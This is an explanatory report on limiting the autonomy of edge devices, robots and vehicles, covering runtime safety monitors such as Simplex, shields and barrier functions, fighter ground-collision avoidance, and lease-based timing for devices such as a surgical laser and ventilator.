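# Bounded autonomy at the edge: limiting what connected devices, vehicles and robots may decide alone

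## What does it mean to limit a device's autonomy, and why let it act locally?

Bounded autonomy is a machine's freedom to act without outside approval, within limits that it cannot change. It matters most for edge devices, which sense, compute and act where the effect occurs rather than in a remote data centre. Home thermostats, insulin pumps, warehouse robots, drones and driverless cars are all edge devices. Small devices often reach the wider network through a gateway, a local computer that connects a group of them and can control them.

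The planner is the component of such a machine that proposes actions, and it can be very simple. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares five machines, from a thermostat to a driverless car. The thermostat switches its heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum, and that rule is its whole decision process. The car has to compute plans as it drives, because the number of other road users changes and it cannot control their moves. Other planners run on a policy learned from data, or on a language model. Sifakis does not count the thermostat as autonomous, because it follows one fixed rule and its readings need no interpretation. That distinction matters less for questions about limits, because a thermostat still heats a house without human approval, and a faulty one can overheat it.

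A fallback is what a machine does when it reaches a limit, fails or loses contact. It might stop, slow down, return to base, hold its last setting or call a person. Choosing the fallback can be as hard as choosing the limit, since a stop that is harmless on a pavement is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Reasons for acting locally

The plainest reason to let a device act locally is delay. If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) asks a distant server whether to brake and the answer takes 100 milliseconds, the car travels 3 metres before it can begin braking. If the link drops for two seconds, it travels 60 metres. A pavement robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers only 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so it could leave more of its choices to a server. The car can still leave its choice of route to a server, because that decision, unlike braking, can usually wait a few seconds.

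Connections also fail altogether. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disaster-response robot that a distant operator drives while the link is good. When the link is poor, the robot may have to do more on its own to carry on with the rescue. It then has the most freedom when nobody can watch it. Limits that exist only on the operator's screen can't constrain it at that point, so the robot has to carry them on board.

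A gateway shortens the delay but does not always solve the problem of lost connections. *Evaluating Device-First Continuum AI (DFC-AI) for Autonomous Operations in the Energy Sector* (2025) describes gateways in industrial systems as typically extensions of a cloud service that depend on that service and manage devices with little intelligence. Such "local" equipment may stop making decisions when the internet connection fails.

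Privacy is another reason to let devices act locally. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) contrasts AI agents that run on the device or gateway, where the data stay local, with agents on small chips that depend on a remote model and so need encryption and proof of the device's identity. The paper bases this argument on the systems' design and does not measure leaks. Local processing avoids sending data over the internet, but a gateway that stores a year of household recordings is still a target for theft.

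Finally, there are too many decisions for people to make. A machine that revises its planned motion ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour, and a fleet of a thousand such machines makes 10,000 a second. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, names rapid decision-making and large volumes of varied data among the problems that autonomy can ease. People cannot approve every choice, but they can still write the rules and review the exceptions.

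### Five kinds of limit

Permission for a device to act alone is vague until someone specifies which actions it covers, under what conditions it applies, how long it lasts, how much total effect the actions may have, and who can override the device. A hypothetical robot that delivers groceries along city pavements can illustrate all five limits.

| Kind of limit | The delivery robot's rule |
|---|---|
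| Actions | It may drive, stop, wait and unlock its lid for a valid code. It may not push gates or enter lifts. |
| Conditions | It drives only on mapped pavements in one district, below 6 km/h, and never on ice. |
| Duration | Its permission to drive lapses after ten minutes unless the control room renews it. |
| Total effect | It may release goods worth €300 a day. Beyond that, a person checks first. |
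| Override | Any passer-by can press the stop button, and a dispatcher can send it home. Only the safety engineer can raise a limit. |

Each rule catches failures that the others miss. If the code reader breaks and accepts any number, every unlocking is still a permitted action, in a permitted place, during a permitted period, and only the cap on total value stops the robot from giving away its stock all day. The rule on duration, which engineers call a lease, similarly limits a robot that has lost contact. The override rule covers both stopping the robot and loosening its limits, and designers ought to treat these separately. It is usually reasonable to let almost anyone stop the robot, but not to let almost anyone loosen its limits, which would not constrain the planner if it could loosen them itself.

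Some designs enforce several of these restrictions by limiting what the planner can request. In *Autonomy in Check* (2026), a design for defending networks at the edge, the planner can choose from only six requests: watch traffic, slow it, send it for heavier inspection, isolate non-critical devices, ask an operator, or return to an earlier approved state. Four of the six have a scope and a time limit. The list includes no request to isolate a critical device, so the planner cannot ask for that.

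*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which covers AI agents more generally, puts more weight on evidence and reversal. Its version, "bounded delegation", requires an account of which actions a system may take, under what conditions, with what evidence, and with what review or rollback. The five-part list can include evidence as a condition and rollback as a form of override, but a designer could easily forget them. The delivery robot can turn back from a wrong street but cannot recover groceries that a stranger has carried off, which is a good reason to limit unlocking more tightly than driving.

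### Why one number is not enough

Engineers have long described a machine's freedom more briefly, as a level. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, with less human intervention at each step up. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the scale by function, so that collecting information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out can each have its own level. On that scheme, the delivery robot might score high for steering and low for deciding what to do about a damaged parcel.

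Levels of automation then spread to design standards. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, includes a table of them, and the engineering body SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

A scale of human involvement gives two delivery robots the same level if both travel without asking permission, even if one may do so only for ten minutes at a time on mapped pavements and the other may go anywhere, all day, without any limits. SAE's Level 4 similarly indicates that a car drives itself only in limited areas or circumstances, called its operational design domain, but not which ones.

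The single scale also combines things that vary separately. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that defined autonomy or implied a definition. In 178 of these, autonomy meant, at least in part, how little a human operator intervenes. Kim and colleagues argue that human involvement and robot involvement are independent. A remotely driven robot and a drone swarm may both keep an operator busy, but the swarm does far more goal-directed work on its own. Confusing the two kinds of involvement may explain why one study in their review links more autonomy to more trust and another links it to less. Kim and colleagues suspect that one study measured human intervention and the other measured the robot's cognitive abilities.

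Several specialists question whether levels of autonomy are useful at all. In slides on its autonomy work, the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning the effort to define them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that models based on levels may not describe how operators really behave. A level is still a convenient label for how much attention a person must give a machine, but it is a poor way to specify what the machine may do.

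### Bounded, variable and adjustable autonomy

The idea of bounded autonomy predates the current interest in AI agents. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which defines autonomy as allowing a system's action to be automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter about military systems, Schraagen bases the concept on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that human rationality is bounded. People cannot work through most problems in full, so they build a simplified model of the situation, act sensibly within it and settle for an option that is good enough. Schraagen argues that machines are limited in the same way. Their capacity for autonomy is very small compared with the variety of environments they would have to adapt to, and they behave autonomously only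 with respect to a simplified model of the world.

Schraagen builds on Kaber's three tests of autonomy: viability (the machine can keep functioning in its environment), independence (it needs no help) and self-governance (it sets its own goals and strategy). Kaber considers a machine that fails any of these tests merely automated. Schraagen relaxes them, so that a machine has bounded autonomy if it performs a few functions for a short time, under goals that people have given it. He also separates platform autonomy, such as a weapon's ability to select and engage a target, from mission autonomy, which covers what the machine should do and within which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who do much of that work before anyone switches the machine on.

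Naval guns show how much depends on the way people write the constraints. Systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s and use no AI, defend ships against incoming threats. A person activates them, and operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach. Within those values, the gun fires without further approval. It will also destroy a friendly target that matches them. The limits work as written in that case, but a target's speed and angle of approach don't establish that it is hostile.

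In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for one of five levels of autonomy in software security. At that level, a system may take reversible actions that people have authorised in advance, while a person can veto or halt it. Schraagen uses the term mainly for what a machine can do, and Ghanem for what people let it do. A sound design needs both kinds of limit, and permits the machine to act only where its simplified model of the world still holds.

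Variable autonomy is different from bounded autonomy, despite the similar names. Reinmund and colleagues, who reviewed 42 papers, define it as changing a robot's level of autonomy during operation as the context changes. Other authors call much the same thing adjustable, sliding or adaptive autonomy. Researchers study who starts a change, why and when. A delivery robot has variable autonomy if a dispatcher steers it across busy junctions and it drives itself elsewhere. Its 6 km/h speed limit is a bound, and it applies in both modes. If the robot can switch modes itself, the rule for switching also needs a limit, or the robot could escape a restriction by moving to a freer mode.

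### Two kinds of error

A limit on a machine's autonomy can wrongly allow a harmful action, or it can wrongly stop the machine, block it or make it request help when it would have acted safely. Such needless interventions can also cause harm. Schraagen mentions self-driving cars that cause rear-end collisions by braking hard for pigeons on the road, though he gives no figure for how often this happens. Reinmund and colleagues warn that a care robot with too much or too little autonomy may leave a patient without medication or take away a person's sense of independence.

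Sifakis's account of planning shows why safety alone is not a sufficient test. In his example, a plan has to keep the system out of a state called Bad, whatever the environment does, and also has to reach a state called Target. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot may avoid Bad, but it delivers nothing and so never reaches Target.

A stricter rule for when a robot may cross a road prevents more dangerous crossings but also rules out more safe ones. Suppose the robot measures the gap before the next car. Every gap is either 8 seconds, which is long enough to cross, or 4 seconds, which is not. The measurements follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the robot crosses when the measured gap is at least 6 seconds, it accepts about 16% of the dangerous gaps and refuses about 16% of the safe ones. If the limit is 8 seconds, it accepts only about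 2% of the dangerous gaps but refuses half of the safe ones.

For every hundred gaps on a road where nine in ten are safe, the stricter rule prevents about 1.4 dangerous crossings but adds about 31 refusals. Any limit involves this trade-off because the two sets of measurements overlap.

Better sensing shrinks the overlap. Halving the scatter to 1 second and returning the limit to 6 seconds reduces both error rates to about 2%.

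A better fallback makes each refusal less disruptive. The operator can keep the strict rule if a refusal only means waiting for the next gap, since 31 refusals then add a few minutes. If each refusal shuts the robot down until a worker arrives with a van, the rule ruins the service and the operator will be tempted to loosen it. A fallback that gives the robot time to look again can also reduce both errors directly, because the average of four independent readings has half the scatter of one.

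Some limits may not prevent any useful action. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a test on business software in which an unrestricted AI model finished 17 of 25 tasks and made two unsafe changes, while a version with restricted actions and extra checks finished 23. Twenty-five office tasks are weak evidence about a robot on a pavement, where the hard cases are actions that are right at one moment and wrong at the next. But the result does fit the simpler case of an action that is never right, where blocking it removes a way to fail and gives up nothing useful.

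## How can a simple safety check limit a complex planner?

An outright ban is suitable only for actions that are never acceptable. Driving at 1.5 m/s is reasonable in an open corridor but dangerous half a metre from a wall, so limiting it requires a runtime monitor. This is a component that checks each proposed action or the current state while the machine runs, and can block, alter or replace the action.

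The alternative to a safety check is to prove in advance that the planner will never propose anything dangerous. In commercial aviation, designers must show that safety holds under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). No test programme can fly that many hours, and a large neural network is usually too complex for a rigorous proof.

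A monitor has a simpler task than a planner. To protect a robot in a corridor, it only has to check whether the robot can still stop, regardless of how the planner chose the route. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor separately from the planner. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, this verification does not get harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the planner changes.

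### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) recounts. It joins an unverified high-performance controller, which is the planner, to a simple verified safety controller. A verified decision module chooses between them in every control cycle:

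1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The planner proposes an action.
3. The decision module works out the worst state that the machine could be in at the end of the cycle if it took that action.
4. If the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the action goes ahead. If not, the safety controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the module can hand control back to the planner.

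The fourth step depends on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the safety controller can guarantee that the machine stays recoverable forever. A common switching rule shrinks this set by a margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of one cycle. If a robot can approach a wall at no more than 1.5 m/s and the module checks ten times a second, the margin is 15 centimetres, which the robot cannot cross between two checks.

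The fifth step, returning control to the planner, needs its own rule. If the module returns control as soon as the robot is back inside the set, the planner may drive straight at the wall again, and the robot will switch rapidly between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this "chatter" can wear out motors and make the ride unpleasant. A latched design avoids it by keeping the safety controller in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed delay or a human check. However, the machine then spends longer under its less capable controller.

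### Why the switch has to come early

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has not yet broken a rule, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to act while the car can still stop, rather than wait until a collision has happened or is imminent.

A machine moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop if it immediately brakes at its maximum deceleration a. Real machines also travel some distance while their sensors, software and brakes respond, and a cautious designer has to assume that an untrusted planner might be accelerating the machine during that time. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor and takes half a second to respond.

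| Assumptions | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, no delay | 1.1 m |
| Half-second delay at steady speed | 1.9 m |
| Half-second delay while the planner accelerates at 1 m/s² | 2.9 m |
| The same, on a wet floor that halves the braking | 4.9 m |

A monitor that uses the values in the last row starts braking almost 5 metres from the wall. On a dry floor, with a planner that was about to slow down anyway, at least 3 metres of that distance is unnecessary. In a room 4 metres long, the robot could never reach 1.5 m/s. The separation distances between robots and people come from the same calculation.

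Relaxing the worst-case assumptions would recover some of this space, but faster hardware can do so without adding risk. If the robot responds in a tenth of a second, the distance in the last row falls from 4.9 to 2.7 metres. A sensor that reliably detects a wet floor would also help, because the monitor could then use the longer distance only when the floor is wet.

For a robot and a wall, the designer can write the whole set of recoverable states as a formula before the robot moves. More complex machines have too many combinations of position, speed and attitude for that. Their monitors can instead simulate the fallback from the current state many times a second and switch to it when the simulated path comes too close to danger. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation becomes more sensitive to noise and model errors the further ahead it runs.

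### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The planner can be software or a human pilot, because the monitor does not depend on how either one works. ASTM International's standard practice for runtime assurance, F3269, covers aircraft systems with functions too complex to verify by conventional means.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture applies the idea to several hazards at once. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* that its monitors report threats to a separate decider and cannot take control themselves. The decider puts human safety first, avoiding property damage second and the mission last. Without it, the terrain and traffic monitors could issue conflicting commands. For example, the terrain monitor could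 command a climb into an aircraft that the traffic monitor was trying to avoid.

A bad planner is unacceptable in flight even with a monitor. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as extra confidence on top of some confidence in the planner. A planner that kept pushing against its limits would also get little done, because the fallback would control the machine much of the time.

### Shields for learned policies

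Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, and a real machine can crash during that training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) proposed a monitor called a shield to prevent such errors. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

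To build a shield, a designer treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system in safe states whatever the environment does. This definition turns Sifakis's requirement about the state called Bad into a test that software can apply to each action.

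The shield has to look ahead, as in the water tank controller that Alshiekh and colleagues use as one of their examples. A tank might overflow at 100 litres and have a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a step and must stay open for three steps once it opens. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but it could add 6 litres before the valve can be closed. The shield therefore has to refuse to open the valve at any level above 94 litres.

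Shields can also allow a chosen amount of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes a shield once, before training, and lets the designer set the risk threshold. Its tests use small grid worlds, including one where an agent on slippery ground has to reach a goal without sliding into lava and another where it has to escape an adversary. The paper reports that assuming the worst about the adversary let the agent concentrate on its task instead of having to learn evasion by getting caught.

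That advantage may not carry over to a crowded pavement. A shield that assumed pedestrians might chase the robot, which they rarely do, would rule out most useful movement. The model can also have too many states. A machine described by ten variables with ten values each has 10 billion, so designers have to simplify the model before they can solve the game. The shield then protects against dangers in the simplified model, which may leave out some real ones.

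### Control barrier functions and the price of caution

A Simplex monitor leaves the planner alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function instead tightens the limit gradually as the machine gets closer to danger. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

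where γ, the Greek letter gamma, is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross. In each cycle, the filter lets the planner's action through if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

Take a robot at distance d from a wall, which it must not approach closer than 0.5 metres. The natural choice is h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed u, then h falls at rate u, and the condition becomes

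u ≤ γ(d − 0.5)

At 2 metres from the wall, γ = 1 per second allows the robot to approach at 1.5 m/s, and γ = 0.5 per second allows 0.75 m/s. If the planner commands an approach at 1 m/s, the first filter leaves the speed unchanged and the second cuts it by a quarter. Neither filter limits driving parallel to the wall, because d does not change.

Suppose the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s and it starts 3.5 metres from the wall. With γ = 1, it can drive at full speed until it is 2 metres away, and it gets within 10 centimetres of the margin after 3.7 seconds. With γ = 0.5, it has to start slowing at once and takes 6.8 seconds to get that close. A robot that makes 500 such approaches a day loses about 26 minutes to the stricter setting, even on days when nothing would have gone wrong without it.

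The faster setting may still be unsafe, because the condition assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, and the robot in the earlier table cannot. At 1.5 m/s and 2 metres from the wall, it has 1.5 metres left before the margin but needs 1.9 metres to stop, so a stop from there would leave it about 12 centimetres from the wall. At 0.75 m/s, it needs less than 0.7 metres to stop. The designer can use the smaller γ or, better, build the response time and braking distance into h, so that the filter slows the robot only as much as its brakes require.

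Engineers disagree about whether gradual filters or switches work better in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and describe barrier filters as smooth, but say they need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a weakness of safety filters and favors Simplex for machines with little computing power. The two sources may be describing different implementations, since a smooth condition can still produce jerky commands if the computer checks it too slowly.

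### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The strongest field evidence for runtime monitors comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The planner here is the pilot. The system is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

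Warnings alone had not solved the problem. Amy Burns, who manages the Air Force's collision avoidance programme, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite the earlier systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and Hook and colleagues cite research in which pilots soon ignored warnings that sounded too often.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how the system compares that path with stored terrain data and acts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain. The F-16's only recovery manoeuvre is to roll until its wings are level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and the pilot can interrupt it at any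 point.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's shouts over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

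The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a sensor or subsystem it relies on has failed. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from a group that builds open-source versions, gives the reason for this order: pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

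In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then measured how much longer each pilot could have waited to pull up and still missed the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts when less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the designers do not count the intervention as a nuisance. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. Pilots who need to fly lower can select a mode with smaller buffers and accept less protection.

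The number of recorded saves has risen slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) once counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later gave 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin now gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, or about one aircraft a year. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli division said the totals were at least that high, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on plans to fit the system to Israeli F-16s.

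The system's developers supplied these counts, and each save rests on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder when the pilot was only distracted. Stronger support comes from the FAA VAIL Project, which reports no such crash involving an F-16 in more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. But none of these sources includes a count of needless fly-ups, so they don't show how many interruptions the Air Force accepted for each life saved.

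The US Navy is now looking to adopt the technology too. The Navy said in its 2026 budget request that it could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes tests in which a comparable system pulled an older F/A-18 away from a simulated collision seconds before impact.

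### The same idea in a light aircraft

Hook and colleagues measured both kinds of error for a version of the system that NASA designed for small aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.5% of collisions. They then replayed more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, and found that the system would have intervened needlessly in over 30% of them.

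Most of the trouble was near runways, where a safe landing looks much like an imminent crash. The researchers tested suppressing the system inside rectangles around known runways on 2,318 stretches of flight from March 2021. The share of stretches without any intervention rose from 40% to 66%, and the number of interventions fell from 3,482 to 1,819, which is still about two per hour of flight. Many came from pilots practising repeated landings or simulated emergencies.

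The replay may overstate the problem. The tracking data gave position and velocity about once a second, so the researchers estimated the aircraft's bank angle, and they had no record of the wind. Even so, pilots would leave the system on only if better data removed nearly all of these interventions. If one flight in 100,000 were about to hit the ground, a 30% rate would mean about 30,000 flights with needless interventions for each real emergency.

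A fighter has two advantages over a light aircraft. It has enough thrust to climb out of most situations with one manoeuvre, so the monitor can wait until very late to intervene. Light aircraft climb poorly, and the FAA VAIL Project says their systems need at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. Fighters also spend less flying time practising landings at small airfields.

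The ranking of requirements does not transfer to every machine either. When Auto GCAS detects a faulty sensor and switches itself off, a trained pilot is still flying. If a monitor on a driverless machine switched itself off, nothing would check the unverified planner. Such a machine should treat a failed monitor as a reason to stop, even though this causes more needless interventions than a fighter pilot would accept.

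### What the guarantee assumes

A verified monitor guarantees safety only if the machine matches the description its designers verified, starting with what it senses. If a robot's sensor reports that a wall 2 metres away is 3 metres away, a barrier filter with γ = 1 will permit 2.5 m/s, even though its mathematics is correct. Auto GCAS similarly depends on GPS and stored terrain data, which may omit a new radio mast.

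The model of how the machine moves can also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Worn brakes, a heavy load or a wet floor can make a robot differ from its model this much. Designers can allow for a range of conditions instead of just one, but every condition they add makes the monitor more cautious, as the stopping distances showed.

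The system must also be able to reach a safe state. For a robot on a level floor, that usually means stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe state may be a repeated circle, and a spacecraft's may be an orbit. Even these are temporary, because the aircraft, for example, will run out of fuel. Where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, a monitor that can only brake will create a hazard whenever it intervenes.

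The monitor has to run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a system safe only if the decision module and the safety controller both work correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the planner, a fault in that system can disable all three. Separate hardware reduces this risk, as do "heartbeat" signals, whose absence shows that a component has stopped.

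Finally, a safety check only guards against the dangers its designers specified. A monitor that only prevents collisions will not stop a delivery robot from leaving groceries with a stranger or getting stuck in a dead end with a flat battery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes existing car monitors for this kind of gap, since they mostly check for collisions and for leaving the road. It adds a check on whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

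### Reducing caution when perception is uncertain

These assumptions are hardest to satisfy with learned perception. A laser rangefinder has a known error that hardly changes, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images may be accurate in daylight and badly wrong in glare. The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest expected error from every reading. If the robot's camera-based estimate can be wrong by up to 0.6 metres, a wall that appears to be 2 metres away might be only 1.4 metres away, so with γ = 1 the speed limit falls from 1.5 to 0.9 m/s.

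That is wasteful if errors of 0.6 metres occur only in glare. Suppose the error in ordinary light never exceeds 0.1 metres. A monitor that adjusts its allowance for error to the light can permit 1.4 m/s most of the time and 0.9 m/s in glare. But its guarantee now also depends on detecting glare, and if a second neural network does that, the designer faces the same problem with the second network.

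A statistical allowance has a similar weakness. If it covers 99% of readings, a robot that takes ten readings a second will get one outside it about every ten seconds on average. An isolated error may do little harm, because the next reading corrects it, but errors from a camera facing the sun can last several seconds, long enough for the robot to hit the wall.

Recent work has made more progress on the other source of caution, the limited fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* deals with Simplex designs with several candidate fallbacks, and notes that earlier designs combined backup controllers to reduce caution. If a robot can only brake, the monitor must act while there is still room to stop. If it can also swerve into space it has confirmed is empty, the monitor can wait until both options are about to disappear.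 Hobbs and colleagues describe the same approach in an aircraft collision-avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres.

More fallbacks mean more to verify, and the right moment to use each one depends on the machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* applies Simplex to two systems with learned components and stresses that designers must create a new switching rule for each use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) likewise pairs a learned path-following controller with a conventional one that takes over when the learned controller's actions look unsafe. These designs protect against a learned planner's bad decisions, but much less so if the planner and the monitor rely on the same wrong information about their surroundings. If a machine uses a neural network to see, its monitor should therefore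 have at least one sensor, such as a rangefinder or a bumper switch, that does not depend on that network.

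## How can authority expire, and what should a machine do when contact is lost?

A monitor with its own sensors can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but it cannot detect that the customer has cancelled the order, that the police have closed the street ahead or that nobody in the control room is watching any more. This information reaches a machine only through its connection. Designers therefore have to decide how long a machine may keep acting on old permission after the connection fails, and what it should do when that time runs out.

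### Watchdogs, heartbeats and leases

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down towards zero while a machine operates. Working software resets it many times a second. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero, and the hardware restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors.

Heartbeats, regular messages whose absence reveals a failure, do a similar job between two machines. Suppose a control room sends a heartbeat every second over a network that loses 5% of messages at random. A robot that stopped at the first missing message would stop about three times a minute. If it waited for three missing messages in a row, it would stop needlessly about once every two hours and twenty minutes. Waiting for five would reduce that to about once every 39 days, but the robot would take around five seconds to notice a real failure. Networks also tend to lose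 messages in bursts, so long runs of losses are more common than this calculation suggests.

A lease, such as the delivery robot's ten-minute permission to drive, makes stopping the default. The robot needs a renewal to keep driving, so it stops when the lease expires if that message is lost, whereas a lost stop command would leave it driving.

Every lease involves at least two clocks, which never agree exactly. Suppose a control room lets one robot at a time into a narrow tunnel. If the first robot's clock runs slow, the control room might admit a second robot before the first one's clock shows that its permission has expired. *T-Lease* (2021) describes a protocol for distributed computer systems that subtracts an allowance for clock drift from the holder's lease and adds it to the granter's. The holder also starts counting when it sends its request, not when the reply arrives. With a 10-second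 lease, an allowance of 0.1 seconds and a reply that takes 0.4 seconds, the robot has 9.5 seconds left when the reply arrives, while the control room waits 10.1 seconds after granting the lease before admitting another robot. If the lease runs out before the reply arrives, the robot stays blocked and asks again.

### A lease for a laser and a ventilator

Computer scientists first used leases to keep copies of data consistent across a network. Software can often repair a mistake there by returning to an earlier state, but a physical machine usually cannot. *A Lease Based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2015) adapted leases to machines whose mistakes may be permanent. An earlier paper, *Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control* (2010), presented a proven design for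 medical devices but left safety during a network disconnection for later work.

The main example in the 2015 paper is surgery on the windpipe. A ventilator supplies an anaesthetised patient with oxygen, and the surgeon cuts with a laser. If the laser fires while the windpipe is full of oxygen, the patient's throat can catch fire. The ventilator therefore has to pause before the laser starts and stay paused until after the laser stops, but a long pause would suffocate the patient. So the safe state is off for the laser but running for the ventilator.

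The two devices communicate by radio through a base station, which acts as supervisor and grants the leases. In the settings that Tan and colleagues tested, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The surgeon asks for the laser, and the scalpel sends a request to the supervisor.
2. If the patient's blood oxygen is above 92% and the supervisor has been idle for at least 13 seconds, it asks the ventilator to accept a lease.
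3. The ventilator accepts, waits 3 seconds and pauses. It may pause for 35 seconds and then needs 6 more to return to normal.
4. When the ventilator's acceptance arrives, the supervisor approves the laser. The scalpel waits 10 seconds, fires for up to 20 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to shut down.
5. Each device returns to its safe state when its own timer runs out. The surgeon or the supervisor can end the procedure sooner, but the return does not depend on a message from either.

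The design allows up to 3 seconds for the messages between the ventilator's acceptance and the laser's approval. If nobody ends the procedure early, the settings produce this timetable:

| Event | Seconds after the ventilator accepts |
|---|---|
| Ventilator pauses | 3 |
| Laser starts | 10 to 13 |
| Laser is fully off | 31.5 to 34.5 |
| Ventilator begins its return | 38 |
| Ventilator runs normally again | 44 |

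Tan and colleagues prove that the order always holds if the time settings meet seven conditions, most of them simple inequalities. The condition for the end of the procedure is that the ventilator's 3 seconds of waiting and 35 of pausing (38 in total) must exceed the 3 seconds for messages plus the laser's 10, 20 and 1.5 (34.5 in total). If a designer let the laser fire for 25 seconds instead of 20 and changed nothing else, the laser and message times would total 39.5 seconds and the guarantee would no longer hold.

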